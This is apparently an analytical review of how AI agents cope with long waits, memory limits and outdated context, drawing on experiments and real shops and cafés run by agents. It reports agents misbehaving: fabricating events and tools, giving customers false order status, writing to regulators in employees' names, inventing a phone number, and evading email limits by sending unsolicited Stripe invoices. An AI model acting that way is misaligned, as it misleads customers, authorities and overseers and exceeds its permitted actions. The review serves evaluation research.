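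If an agent's notes state only its conclusions, it can't look back and notice that the evidence for a guess was weak, as it might with a full history. If the shop's agent suspects on Tuesday that a supplier is dishonest and writes "supplier is dishonest" in its notes, it may cancel a good order on Friday. In MerchantBench, two agents acted on false beliefs for long periods because they had stored them in memory.

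How much an agent depends on its notes after a restart varies with the task. In web research, success fell from 53% when the agent was interrupted a quarter of the way through to 35% when it was interrupted at three-quarters. In programming, success rose from 64% to 86% between the same two points, and even without a summary the agent finished 72% of the tasks interrupted at three-quarters. Program files stay on the disk, whereas search findings exist only in the history. Similarly, a shop's agent can look up an order in its email, but perhaps not its reason for rejecting a cheaper supplier.

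The objection is therefore right that short notes should make agents less likely to continue a long pattern of behaviour, but notes also leave out information and make uncertain claims look certain. The goal-drift experiments do not show which effect is larger, because their agents inherited whole histories. Someone could test this by giving one group of agents GPT-4o mini's full trading history and another group only the notes that model wrote about its work.

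### When the world changes

An agent can have a perfect record of the past and still fail because the record is out of date. Experiments can create this problem without a long wait. *When Agent Context Goes Stale* (2026) alters a file, lets the agent read it, and then restores the original. The agent has to answer from the restored file, although its context contains the altered version. *EnvOS* (2026) also changes a value after the agent has seen it. Its control runs make a change at the same point that is irrelevant to the task, which separates the effect of outdated information from the effect of an interruption.

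Partway through a task, *ScrambleToolBench* (2026) changes how the tools work. Qwen 3.6 27B then averaged 3.67 calls per task with commands that no longer worked, while Gemini 3.5 Flash averaged 0.93. Giving the agents a memory lowered these figures to 2.05 and 0.44, but raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's from 2.38 to 2.76, perhaps because it stored the old commands and did not update them. Outdated facts can be harder to notice in a shop, where an old price or delivery date may not produce an error message.

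### Varying the date without a wait

Su, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Agents Keep Up with Time?*, came closest to varying elapsed time alone. In one example, a user books a medical check-up for 6 May, and the assistant stores advice to fast beforehand and rest early. The user later asks how to plan the evening. The researchers kept the conversation, notes and question identical and changed only the date on a simulated clock, which the agent could read with a tool. They set the date to one day before the appointment, 30 days after or 120 days after.

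Across 940 responses from five models, including versions of DeepSeek and Qwen, the agents reliably looked up the date. Yet some told the user to prepare for the appointment even after noting in their reasoning that it had passed. Putting the current date in the question reduced this mistake, and stating that the appointment had passed eliminated it. Agents that avoided the mistake often assumed, without evidence in the notes, that the user had attended.

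A harness can easily do this calculation for the agent. When it wakes the shop's agent, it could include "the delivery was due two days ago; no arrival recorded" with the date. The experiment tested only a single reply after each simulated gap, so it does not show what happens over many waits.

Cheng and colleagues, who studied temporal blindness, also changed only the timestamps in their conversations. Maldaner and colleagues used real time, stretching tasks from 10 to 40 minutes, but the longer runs also gave agents time for more checks, which produced more text. The table groups the experiments by what they varied.

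| What varied | Experiments | What stayed the same |
|---|---|---|
| Text and outside pressure | Arike and colleagues | The trading rules; no compaction |
| Author of the history | Menon and colleagues | The goal and the pressure; no compaction |
| Errors in the context | Sinha and colleagues, *Contextual Drag*, *Pigeonholing* | The type of problem; no waits |
| Length of an error-free history | *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* | The rules of the task |
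| Compaction | Wang and colleagues, Chen | The later request |
| Frequency of compaction | *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* | The tasks and the harness |
| Author of the summary | Chen and colleagues | The task, surroundings, agent and action limit |
| The outside world | *When Agent Context Goes Stale*, *EnvOS*, *ScrambleToolBench* | The goal of the task |
| The date the agent sees | Su and colleagues, Cheng and colleagues | The conversation |
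| Real idle time alone | None | |

### A test of idle time alone

The missing experiment could use a small version of the shop. An agent places an order, waits for the delivery notice and then restocks the shelves, six times in all. Each wait lasts a minute in one group, an hour in another and a day in a third. All groups get the same model version, instructions, messages and prices, and compaction happens at the same points. The harness sends the agent nothing during a wait, so longer waits add no text.

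Agents word their emails differently each time, even with identical instructions. The researchers could average this out over many runs, or start every run from the same recorded history and test one wait at a time.

In each group, the agent would see real dates in half of the runs and no dates in the other half. If the day-long group did worse even without dates, the cause would have to be outside the context, such as an expired login, a lost timer or a change to the model by the provider. If it did worse only with dates, the problem would be how the agent uses its knowledge of the time. Further groups could each add one cause, such as half-hourly checks, an extra compaction during each wait, or a change in prices.

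Detecting a fall in success from 90% to 80% would take about 200 runs per group, with the usual 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting the fall if it is real. A run with six day-long waits takes six days, but all the runs can wait at the same time, and the model fees should be about the same as for one-minute waits. A group with no waits would also help estimate γ, the penalty per wait in the extended version of METR's equation.

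## Shops and cafés run by agents for months

Since early 2025, Andon Labs, the company behind Vending-Bench, has put agents in charge of office vending machines, a shop in San Francisco and a café in Stockholm. Because these businesses are real, the agents cannot skip ahead to the next delivery. They sometimes lost track of orders, deadlines and their own rules from one day to the next, but the most expensive single mistakes in the published accounts came from bad pricing and from customers who talked the agents into giving goods away.

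| Business | Period | Model | What people did | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project Vend, first phase | About a month, spring 2025 | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | Restocked, played the wholesaler | Lost money |
| Project Vend, second phase | Several months, to December 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4, then 4.5 | Restocked, checked purchases, rescued bad deals | Few loss-making weeks by the end |
| Seven office machines | To August 2025 | Six models | Restocked, ordered, paid refunds, intervened regularly | Over $14,000 in sales, no meaningful profit |
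| Andon Market, San Francisco | From April 2026 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Served customers, acted as legal employer | Still loss-making in September |
| Andon Café, Stockholm | From April 2026 | Google's Gemini | Made and served the coffee | Still no profit in November |

### Project Vend

Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes the first of these businesses, a shop in the company's San Francisco office made up of a small refrigerator, some baskets and a self-checkout tablet. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, was told to make a profit and not to let its balance fall below zero. It could search the web, change prices and talk to customers on Slack, a workplace messaging service. It kept notes because the shop's full history would not fit in its context window. Andon Labs restocked the shop for an hourly fee and, without the agent's knowledge, also acted as its wholesaler.

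The shop's value fell most steeply when Claudius bought many metal cubes and priced them below what it had paid. An employee had asked for a tungsten cube as a joke, others joined in, and the agent quoted prices without looking up the cost. It also ignored an offer of $100 for a six-pack of a Scottish soft drink that sells online for $15. Neither mistake had much to do with waiting, because an agent could make both in its first hour.

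The discounts are harder to classify. Customers talked Claudius into giving out discount codes, and other customers then used those codes to argue down prices it had already quoted. An employee pointed out that a 25% staff discount made little sense when almost every customer was on the staff. Claudius agreed and announced that it would abolish the codes, but within days it was offering them again.

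This is drift in the sense that the agent departed from its own earlier policy. The new policy may have dropped out of its memory, or it may have remembered the policy and still given in to the next person who asked for a discount. Anthropic considers both memory and the model's training as a helpful assistant to be weaknesses. Someone could have checked which explanation was right by asking Claudius what its discount policy was just after it broke the policy. If it had answered correctly, better notes would not have helped.

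### The identity confusion

On the afternoon of 31 March 2025, Claudius referred to a conversation about restocking with a nonexistent person called Sarah at Andon Labs. When a real employee pointed this out, the agent threatened to find another restocking service. During the night it claimed to have signed its contract in person at 742 Evergreen Terrace, the family's home in the cartoon *The Simpsons*. The next morning it promised to deliver goods itself, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie.

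Employees objected that a language model cannot wear clothes, and Claudius tried to send several emails to Anthropic's security team. The episode ended when Claudius noticed that the date was 1 April. Its notes then described a meeting that never took place, in which security told it that someone had modified it to believe it was a person, as an April Fool's joke. Claudius gave the employees this explanation and went back to running the shop.

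Anthropic does not know what triggered the confusion. The agent had been given some false information about its set-up, for instance that it was using email when its messages went through Slack. One false statement was followed by larger ones, much as in the experiments where errors in a model's context make further errors more likely, but nobody reran the night without the first error to test whether it caused the rest. An idle gap is an unlikely cause, since the exchanges went on overnight.

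The recovery is almost as worrying as the confusion, because Claudius returned to normal by inventing another event, a meeting. An agent that later relied on its notes would have found this meeting listed as a fact.

### New tools, procedures and a supervising agent

Anthropic reported on the second phase in December, again under the title *Project Vend* (2025). The company had moved Claudius to newer models and given it a database of customers, suppliers and orders, a web browser, and an inventory list that showed what each item had cost. The agent could also set reminders for itself and collect payment before ordering. It still could not pay for purchases, so a person checked each one. The business grew to four machines in San Francisco, New York and London, and weeks with a negative profit margin became rare.

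Anthropic said that making Claudius follow procedures was among the most effective changes. In the first phase, it had answered requests for new products with a low price and an optimistic delivery date. After the change, it had to research both before replying. Prices went up and the promised waits got longer, but they were more realistic. Realistic delivery dates also make it easier for the agent to resume work, because it has fewer broken promises to deal with a week later.

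A second agent, Seymour Cash, acted as chief executive. It set targets, and financial decisions needed its approval. After it started, discounts fell by about 80% and giveaways by half, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled, and both cost the shop the whole sale. Seymour turned down more than a hundred of Claudius's requests to treat customers leniently but approved about eight times as many. Anthropic thinks the shop may have become profitable despite Seymour. Both agents used the same underlying model, so Seymour tended to miss what Claudius missed.

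The pair also handled idle time badly. Anthropic's staff sometimes arrived in the morning to find that the agents had been writing to each other all night, in messages that ended in talk of "eternal transcendence". There was probably little to do at night, but whenever one agent wrote, the other would reply. Two agents that keep each other active can raise the active share of a night to nearly 100% without doing any work. More forceful prompts eventually reduced the problem. A harness could also hold non-urgent messages between agents until the morning.

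A third agent, Clothius, designed and sold branded clothing and other merchandise, and did better than the chief executive. Anthropic attributes this to the clear division of work, which let Claudius concentrate on food and drink.

Employees continued to exploit the agents, sometimes causing mistakes that better memory would not have prevented. During a vote on a name for the chief-executive agent, one employee convinced Claudius, without evidence, that a whole department had voted for "Big Dawg", then suggested changing the name to "Big Mihir", after a colleague. Claudius confused naming the agent with choosing a chief executive and announced that Mihir had been elected, so the project's overseers had to take back control. Another employee proposed a contract to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance, and both agents were ready to agree until someone told them that a 1958 US law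 bans such contracts.

Results clearly improved over the first phase, but it is hard to tell why, because Anthropic changed the model, the tools, the instructions and the number of agents in overlapping steps. Customers also behaved differently, because many employees got tired of pressing for discounts. Of the additions, only the reminders were aimed directly at waiting, and nobody measured their effect separately.

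### Seven office machines

Andon Labs' *Safety Report* (August 2025) covers seven vending machines in the offices of AI companies and related firms. More than 500 people used them, and sales totaled just over $14,000, or about $2,000 per machine. No agent made a meaningful profit, although Andon Labs stepped in regularly.

These results are probably not independent of Project Vend. Some of the examples involve a business called Vendings and Stuff, the name Claudius chose for its shop, and one deployment had two agents working under a chief executive. Counting the two reports as separate confirmations would overstate the evidence.

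The largest loss in the report came after an agent running on Claude Sonnet 4 announced a "Happy Hour" in which everything cost $1. It offered one customer $50 of store credit at that price, and a second customer asked for a thousand of these credits. The agent agreed to sell $50,000 of credit for $1,000 and then let the customer pay the $1,000 out of the credit. It also accepted an order for a Tesla Cybertruck at $1. The agent might have continued if someone had not asked whether the Happy Hour was financially viable. It then estimated the cost of the goods at about $493,000, against $40 of revenue. It asked Andon Labs for guidance and cancelled orders, so most of the loss never materialized.

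Other failures in the report are more closely related to long waits. Agents sometimes gave customers false information about the status of special orders. Andon Labs attributes many of these cases to details that no longer fitted in the context window, or to agents that did not use a tool to check. An agent can reliably answer a question on Thursday about Monday's order only if it still has the details or looks them up. Memory does not explain every false answer, though. An agent using GPT-5 described in detail a tool for filling Amazon shopping carts that it did not have, and continued to claim it had the tool through several rounds of questions.

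In another case, the wait caused the failure. Customers were asking for refunds, which Andon Labs staff paid by hand, but the staff were slow to respond. After a little over 30 minutes without a reply, the chief-executive agent was writing about a "nuclear" payment crisis and the destruction of its empire. It created many notes and tasks in the same style, and nearly all of them were useless. It could have told the customers that their refunds would be late, set a reminder and ended its turn.

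Andon Labs found that such language tends to escalate as models read their own and each other's messages, until in extreme cases they stop using their tools efficiently. Of the four causes of drift, accumulated text therefore fits this case better than elapsed time. The half hour started the problem, but an agent that had slept until a person replied would have had no messages to escalate.

### Andon Market

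In April 2026, Andon Labs moved from vending machines to a whole shop. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that the company signed a three-year lease in San Francisco's Cow Hollow district and asked an agent called Luna to start a profitable shop there. Luna had a budget of $100,000, a company card and access to the internet. Luna chose the branding, stock, prices and opening hours, and hired the staff. It monitors the shop through security cameras, email and a phone line. The shop sells books, candles, prints, games and branded goods.

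According to Metodo Viral, Luna did not arrange the staff's shifts in time for the day after the opening, then made a rapid series of attempts to correct this. The date was known in advance, so this was the kind of missed deadline that a timer is meant to prevent.

The shop has not met its one financial goal. Luna spent about $13,000 in the opening month, according to Sources' *What happens when AI runs a store*. In August, Stan reported that the shop had made sales but no profit. In mid-September, Schäfer reported in *KI-Geschäft in San Francisco* that it was still running at a loss, but that the staff were content.

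### A dismissal that needed a reminder

The best-documented failure at the shop concerns an employee who was late for 17 of 23 shifts. Stan's article and Barmann (2026), in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*, give the sequence:

1. Around the time of the opening, Luna wrote an employee handbook with rules on attendance.
2. The employee repeatedly arrived late, which sometimes left the shop closed for hours. Over several months, Luna gave increasingly serious warnings and arranged extra training, but did not take any contractual action.
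3. Luna lost track of the policy. Andon Labs wrote that the handbook had "disappeared" from its memory.
4. Andon Labs asked Luna to search its memory for its own rules and then to assess whether the employee was still a good fit.
5. Luna recommended ending the employment.
6. People at Andon Labs reviewed the recommendation and carried it out.

If Luna could find the policy by searching, a copy still existed outside the context window, and Luna had failed to retrieve it. Luna had no reason to search for a rule that nothing in its context mentioned.

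Forgetting explains only part of this, because Luna noticed that the employee was late and responded with warnings. Luna could react to each late arrival, but no event marked when they had together become a reason for dismissal. Pandey (2026), in *AI Boss Fires Human Worker For First Time At San Francisco Store*, describes this as difficulty acting without direct prompts. A scheduled review could supply the prompt. If an employee is late for 74% of shifts, a rule requiring a review after five late arrivals would take effect after about seven shifts on average. Andon Labs already sent its office agents a daily message asking them to reflect on their goals and actions, so a weekly check of attendance against the handbook would be a small addition.

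A third explanation is that Luna was too lenient, like the agents that gave discounts to anyone who asked. The employee seems to have tested Luna's limits. Barmann reports that Luna approved a trip to buy snacks with the company card and then withdrew its approval, but the employee went anyway. Another time, Luna wrote "STOP" because nobody else was there to watch the shop.

It is unclear from this case how much each explanation contributed, because Andon Labs' request both reminded Luna of the policy and raised the question of whether the employee should stay. Barmann thought Luna had been led to its decision. If Andon Labs had first asked only for the attendance rules, it could have seen whether Luna would apply them without further help.

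Luna then moved quickly to fill the vacancy and recommended a candidate who was possibly underqualified and had missed the first interview. It may be easier for an agent to act on a vacancy, which has an obvious next step, than on a problem that builds up over months.

### The Stockholm café

Andon Labs opened its café in mid-April 2026, with an agent called Mona in charge. Nextgov/FCW's *Meet Mona, the AI Who Runs a Stockholm Coffee Shop* (2026) found that it looked like any other coffee shop from the outside. Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, expected a café to be difficult. At a conference reported by Fortune (2026), he said that the agents did better with simpler businesses and that vending machines suited them best.

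Mona started well. PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026), which draws on the company's own account of 4 May, reports that the agent read the lease and made a prioritised list of tasks from it, including the food registration and the deadline for a $13,000 deposit. Within days it had advertised jobs and was choosing whom to interview, and it later hired two baristas. One customer paid it $952 for 300 coffees to give away, and a start-up paid $317 to have a pastry named after it for three months. Mona has to remember both commitments for weeks or months.

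The failures of the first weeks had different sources.

| What Mona did | Consequence | Likely source |
|---|---|---|
| Missed the main wholesaler's deadline five times | Expensive emergency orders, one of which arrived at 5 a.m. and brought in a barista on a day off | No follow-up on a known deadline |
| Placed ten orders with one supplier in 48 hours | $106 in delivery fees | Forgotten orders, or poor planning |
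| Ordered 120 eggs for a kitchen without a stove | Staff could not cook them | Judgement |
| Ordered 22.5 kg of canned tomatoes for fresh sandwiches | A place on the baristas' "Hall of Shame" shelf | Judgement |
| Wrote to city regulators in the names of two employees | Misled a public authority | Judgement |

Willison (2026), in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*, quotes Andon Labs on the eggs and the tomatoes. When the baristas explained that they had no stove, Mona suggested a high-speed oven, and they pointed out that the eggs would probably explode. The canned tomatoes were meant to solve the problem of fresh ones spoiling. Mona had remembered that problem and followed it up, but chose a bad solution.

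Hanna Petersson, who works on the café for Andon Labs, blames the context window for much of the trouble with orders. According to Futurism, she said that the agent, Mona, forgets what it has ordered once the order is no longer in the window, and that it orders bread too late or orders too much. Forgotten orders would explain surplus stock such as the thousands of rubber gloves Mona bought for a handful of staff. They explain ten orders in 48 hours less convincingly, unless the window holds less than two days of the café's history. Mona may instead have placed a new order whenever someone mentioned that something was missing, without waiting to combine several items into one order.

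The missed deadlines are the clearest failures of timing. A wholesaler's deadline can be known in advance, so a timer set for an hour before it would give the agent a turn in which to order. Mona already had many turns, because it managed the baristas on Slack around the clock, but it needed one that came with a reminder to order bread.

### The café's finances

The café took in 44,000 kronor, or about $4,659, in its first two weeks. In May, The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2026) reported sales of more than $5,700 since the opening, and less than $5,000 left from an original budget of over $21,000. Much of the more than $16,000 spent went on one-time setup costs, so subtracting sales from spending would make the café's operations look worse than they were.

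The later figures are a better test, and they are poor. Tuutti (2026), in *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit*, reported in November that the café recorded fewer than 10 purchases on most days. On many days Mona's tokens cost at least as much as the café took in. If the first two weeks' total includes the two special deals, ordinary sales in that period were about $240 a day. Ten customers would have to spend $24 each to match that, which is a lot for coffee and a sandwich, so sales have probably fallen a long way since the opening.

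A manager with so few customers should be idle for most of the day, yet Mona's token costs match the revenue. This may be because Mona is active far more than the business requires, or because the revenue is so small that even modest use costs as much. Counting its turns on a quiet day and recording the reason for each would show which explanation is right.

The café also probably doesn't cover its own costs. It had under $5,000 left in May, and with sales this low it could hardly have paid rent and two baristas' wages until November, so Andon Labs has presumably been covering some of the costs.

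### Comparison, human help and the operator's interest

One shop is enough to show that a failure can happen. The 120 eggs were no use without a stove, and Luna did not apply its own handbook, however a human manager would have done. Judging profit requires a comparison, because many new cafés and shops lose money in their first year under human managers too. Petersson told reporters that a human boss would probably have dismissed the employee who arrived late much sooner. That is plausible, but no person ran a second shop with the same lease and budget for comparison.

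The agents' fame also distorts the sales figures. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution found that many patrons were amused to visit a café run by an AI, and an ordinary new café would not have had those customers. In the offices, fame probably reduced the agent's earnings, because people who enjoyed tricking it cost it money. Andon Labs recorded several attempts to trick the agent each day at every deployment.

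Human help makes it hard to say how long any of these agents worked alone. At the office machines, reviewers stopped an email in which an agent asked the Massachusetts Institute of Technology to license algorithms for a customer's joke order. Andon Labs' staff and friendly customers also reminded agents of their profit goal, and the company found that this kept them on track. At Andon Market, the company employs the workers itself and guarantees their pay, which protects them from a bad decision by the agent, Luna, but also means that Luna does not have all the duties of an employer. The seven months of trading in Stockholm therefore measure how long the business ran, with an unknown number of times when people stepped in to help.

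Changing the model causes a similar problem. Claudius ran on three models in 2025, and the seven office machines used six between them. The shop kept its name and records, but each new model had to work from the notes and orders an older one had left. A month's results after a change might therefore reflect the new model or what it inherited. In the trading experiments by Menon and colleagues, several newer models did worse after taking over another model's history. When changing models, an operator could separate the two effects by also starting a new machine with the new model and empty notes.

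Andon Labs supplies most of the evidence about these businesses and has an interest in how people see them. The Northern Voices' *When Your Boss Is a Bot* quotes the company's stated mission of building "autonomous organizations without humans in the loop", and Faisal describes its product Pion as a platform for autonomous companies. Barmann calls Andon Market a marketing tool. The company has been open about its failures, including embarrassing ones, so it does not seem to be hiding bad results. But reporters repeat the funniest failures, which also brings the company publicity.

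This probably makes failures caused by waiting look rarer than they are. Baristas can display canned tomatoes on a shelf, but there is nothing to display when the agent never calls a supplier back, and a customer who never gets an answer may not return. To count such cases, Andon Labs would have to record every promise and deadline when the agent takes it on, then check on the due date whether the agent met it and whether a person had to remind the agent.

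## Open-ended runs of several days on the internet and in markets

Andon Labs' shops have staff, a lease and regular suppliers. Other experiments give an agent a computer, an open-ended goal and sometimes money, and let it work on the internet for between a day and several months. The waits in these runs are real because the experimenters can't speed up an Apple reviewer or a customer's decision. In one run, nearly all the money went on checking whether a wait was over. In another, most of the agents were inactive for most of the time, and two of them spent their active time sending strangers unwanted emails and invoices.

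### Open-world evaluation

Runs of this kind are examples of what Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*, call open-world evaluations. They list five typical features, none of which is decisive on its own:

- The agent works with live users, services or platforms instead of in a closed test environment.
- The task would take a person days or weeks and has many steps that depend on each other.
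- There is only one task, or a few.
- People may help when the agent meets an obstacle unrelated to the ability under test, such as a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out software.
- The researchers judge the run mainly by reading its logs closely, not by an average score.

The argument for open-ended runs is that benchmark scores can overstate or understate what an agent can do. Benchmark tasks must be precisely specified and gradable by a program. Developers can train models on such tasks, so a high score may not carry over to other kinds of work. An agent may also fail a benchmark task because of a CAPTCHA or a limit on requests. Spending $1,000 on each task is also too expensive for a benchmark with hundreds of tasks, but possible for a single run.

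The results of these runs are hard to compare, because two runs of the same agent may differ more than runs of two different agents. Kapoor and colleagues therefore recommend open-world evaluations for finding out what an agent can do, rather than for ranking models.

Some long runs involve little waiting. The paper's survey includes a compiler that a team of agents at Anthropic wrote over two weeks for about $20,000, and a web browser that hundreds of agents at the software company Cursor worked on for a week without a break. But steady activity does not guarantee progress. When Anthropic had Claude 3.7 Sonnet play the video game *Pokémon Red*, the model was stuck in one cave for about 80 hours. Most children finish the whole game in about 25 hours, according to an essay version of the paper by Kapoor and colleagues.

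### Ten days in Apple's review queue

Kapoor and Kirgis belong to CRUX, the team behind the shadow evaluations of AI research. In its first experiment, CRUX asked Claude Opus 4.6, running in OpenClaw, to build a simple iPhone app and publish it in Apple's App Store. The researchers were less interested in the programming than in the steps around it. The agent had to sign the app, put a privacy policy on a public web page, fill in Apple's forms and pass a review that it could not speed up.

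The main run followed two rehearsals that stopped before submission. The agent took about 45 minutes to write a breathing-exercise app, publish the policy, complete the forms and submit everything. Apple approved the app 10 days later, and it went on sale. If the checks during the wait do not count as work, the agent was active for about 0.3% of the run, the same share as in the example of the shop's four-day delivery.

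| Part of the run | Duration | Model fees |
|---|---|---|
| Building and submitting the app | 45 minutes | $25 |
| Waiting for Apple | 10 days | About $966 |
| Total | 10 days | About $991 |

The two prices quoted for this experiment are $25 for the work and about $1,000 for the whole task, including the wait. About 97% of the money was spent on checking whether Apple had made its decision. Setting up the computer and accounts cost a further $50 and took about eight hours of people's time.

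The researchers had shortened OpenClaw's usual half-hour interval between checks to 5 minutes, which makes 2,880 checks in ten days, at an average cost of about 34 cents each. At one stage the agent was costing $35 an hour, or $2.92 per check. Then, without being asked, it handed the checks to subagents, helper agents that do not carry the full history, and started keeping shorter daily memory files. The cost fell to $3 an hour, or 25 cents per check.

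At the higher rate, the ten days would have cost $8,400. If these were the only two rates, the agent must have made the change after about eight hours of waiting. Until then, each check added another charge for the accumulated history, as in the polling simulations.

The checks were far too frequent, even at 25 cents each. Under the earlier cost model, checking every 5 minutes during a ten-day wait makes sense only if each minute of delay costs $288. If an hour's delay costs the developer $1, the best interval is about 11 hours, so the wait would take 22 checks and cost $5.50. A script that watched the agent's inbox for a message from Apple would probably have cost even less.

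### What went wrong during the review

People intervened five times. Four of the interventions were due to Apple's security rules, the team's own requirement to approve the release, and a crash of OpenClaw, which somebody had to restart. The researchers did not count these as failures of the agent, although the crash matters to anyone who wants an agent to wait for ten days unattended.

The fifth was a failed resumption, in which the agent could not find the login details the team had given it for the Apple account and asked for help. A team member suggested reusing the old details. The agent searched its memory, found a stored access key in the expected hidden folder and resumed its checks without logging in. Luna had similarly lost track of the staff handbook at Andon Market. In both cases, the information still existed, but the agent needed a prompt to look for it.

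The researchers found another error only when they read the logs. Apple's form had a field for a telephone number, and the agent entered one from a range reserved for fiction instead of asking for a real one. The researchers had told the agent that this was an evaluation and that they would count unnecessary requests for help, which may have encouraged it to invent the number. Instructions that discourage questions are risky in any long task, because an agent can make up an answer instead of waiting for one.

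Apple approved the app without objections, so the experiment did not test the hardest kind of wait in this task. After a rejection, the agent would have had to understand a complaint about code it had written days earlier, fix the code and join the queue again. The approval is also weak evidence of quality, since the app has a sound switch that does nothing and its listing includes a screenshot with obvious formatting errors.

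### Seven agents with $300 each

Unlike the App Store agent, which knew what it was waiting for, an agent that has to find its own customers may not know whether there is anything to wait for. Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026) describes a test in which seven leading models each got an unlocked computer, a bank account with $300, an email address, tools for taking payments, and 72 hours of real time. The prompt was "Make as much money as you can, starting now."

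No agent earned anything, apart from $5 that Grok 4.5 paid itself. Together the agents made 27,053 tool calls and sent 2,797 emails, but attracted only 11 genuine visitors. They spent about $360 of their $2,100 in cash. Their model fees were about $2,800, or $400 per agent, which was more than the cash each started with.

Almost every agent chose to sleep for most of the run, and one, Muse, slept for more than 40 hours in a row. What the agents did while awake gave little reason to want them more active. Grok collected about 780 email addresses of job seekers from the programmers' forum Hacker News and repeatedly offered them a CV-rewriting service. One recipient complained publicly about getting roughly three messages a day.

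Qwen 3.8 offered paid audits of public software projects. When it reached the limits on outgoing email, it got around them by using the payment company Stripe, which sends invoices from its own servers. It sent 50 invoices, for a total of $12,350, to people who had ordered nothing. Grok did the same on a smaller scale. Bottleneck Labs stopped both runs and cancelled the invoices, so two of the seven agents did not complete their 72 hours.

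An earlier 24-hour test, described in Bottleneck Labs' *We Gave GPT 5.6 Sol a Real Business*, shows another way of handling slow feedback badly. The agent took over an iPhone app with 61 users. It changed the price six times in the last 12 hours and made the app free just before the deadline. Each price lasted two hours on average, far too short to learn anything from so few users. The run ended with 66 users and no new revenue.

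The same agent also had one successful wait. It asked the founder of a patients' forum for permission to mention the app there, and he answered within a few hours. When the forum's protection against bots kept the agent out, he agreed to post the message himself. Bottleneck Labs also reports that the web browser used up all the computer's memory and the machine froze for three hours, an eighth of the run. The logs contain no sign that the agent noticed the problem, so this idle time was neither a wait nor a decision to stop.

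### When an agent should sleep

Sleeping uses no tokens, so it is a good choice when an agent is waiting for something specific and has nothing else useful to do. Longer sleeps would have saved CRUX hundreds of dollars. An agent that has just emailed 20 possible customers can also reasonably sleep for a few hours, because some of them will need that long to answer and a second email would only annoy them.

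An agent should decide how long to sleep based on what could happen in the meantime. In the 72-hour test, GPT-5.6 Sol advertised a service that would repair a customer's web page within 48 hours. Suppose an agent with this offer went to sleep at hour 10 for 40 hours, and a customer ordered at hour 12. The agent would wake at hour 50 with 10 hours left to do the job. If incoming email could wake it, the same sleep would do no harm.

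An agent has given up if it sleeps when nothing is pending and it still has time, money and untried ideas. The length of Muse's sleep alone does not show whether it was waiting or had given up. A record of what the agent was waiting for, like the one Chang and colleagues propose, would help. An operator could also wake a copy of the agent after two hours and see whether it finds anything worth doing.

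Penalising sleep would be a mistake, however. A score based on activity would have rated Qwen, with its 50 invoices, above an agent that did nothing. Stopping can also be the right decision near a deadline. If only profit on the last day counts, an agent that expects every further advertisement to cost more than it earns should keep its remaining money.

### Fifteen businesses, one of them $18 from breaking even

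Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench* shows that a short deadline can strongly reward inactivity. According to Faisal, three models each started five online businesses of their own design on 30 November 2026. They had $1,000 per business and ran them for 77 hours. The rules banned unsolicited sales messages and required easy refunds, delivery within 24 hours and a product that customers could not get by asking a chatbot. Andon Labs published the results on 5 December.

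| Model | Sales | Revenue | Average loss | Smallest and largest loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $0 | $89 | $18 and $254 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $698 | $203 | $95 and $503 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $128 | $256 | $130 and $311 |

Astra came first without selling anything. It spent only $65 per business on advertising and interpreted the 24-hour rule so strictly that it turned away people who wanted to pay. Andon Labs concluded that Astra had won by working out that doing nothing was the most profitable strategy. A program that did nothing at all would have finished ahead of all 15 businesses, because it would have lost no money.

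The ranking is also uncertain because each average is based on five very different businesses. Fable spent about $840 on a service for printed funeral programmes that brought in $338, while its other four businesses lost an average of $128 each. The $113 gap between Astra and Fable is only 1.3 times its standard error, so it could easily be due to chance. The $167 gap between Astra and Neon is more likely to be real, at about three times its standard error.

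These losses exclude the cost of running the models, so an agent could check for orders every minute without affecting its score. In the App Store experiment, such checks accounted for nearly all of the cost. If Andon Labs had included model fees, an agent that slept until a customer wrote would have had an advantage over one that kept checking.

### Whether customers can respond within 77 hours

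The shop in the earlier example had a four-day delivery, so it could not have received its first order of stock before this test ended. The 24-hour delivery rule excluded such businesses, but customers may still take more than three days to decide.

Advertising data give a rough idea of how much revenue could arrive late. Haus' *Is AppLovin More Than a Hype Channel?* measures the effect of advertising during a campaign, then again with a period afterwards included. The second figure was 1.18 times the first for AppLovin, an advertising company, and 1.39 times for other channels. The data come from campaigns by Haus' clients, which were probably much larger than those of a three-day-old business.

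If late buyers had raised Fable's revenue by 39% at no extra cost, its average loss would have fallen from $203 to about $148. Late sales would therefore probably not have made it profitable, and late refunds would have increased the loss.

A bigger problem was that few visitors bought anything. All 12 sales came through Google Ads, and 1.7% of the clicks on Fable's ads led to a purchase, compared with about 4% for a typical business run by people. Fable's 11 sales imply roughly 650 clicks. If 4% of those clicks had led to purchases at the same average price, Fable would have brought in about $1,640, slightly less than the roughly $1,710 it spent.

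An agent can improve that rate by trying different pages and prices, but 77 hours is much too short for this. Fable got about 130 clicks per business, or 40 a day. At a rate of 1.7%, a business with 130 clicks still has an 11% chance of selling nothing, so an agent with no sales cannot tell whether its page is bad or it was unlucky. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between a page that converts 4% of visitors and one that converts 1.7%, at the usual 5% significance level, it would need about 820 clicks on each. That would take about six weeks at 40 clicks a day.

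The test can therefore show whether an agent sets up a working business quickly and follows the rules while doing so. It reveals little about whether the agent would learn from its customers, because hardly any had time to respond. The time of year also makes the results harder to generalize. One of Fable's two best-selling businesses offered a Santa service in the first days of December, which would have been harder to sell in March.

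### AI Village

In AI Village, agents have weeks to pursue a single goal. Kapoor and colleagues describe it as a project of AI Digest that has been running since April 2025. Several agents each have their own computer and share a group chat. Their goals have included raising money for charity, organising an in-person event, making word games and finding subscribers for a newsletter. People set up the environment but do not otherwise help. The project costs about $50,000 a year to run.

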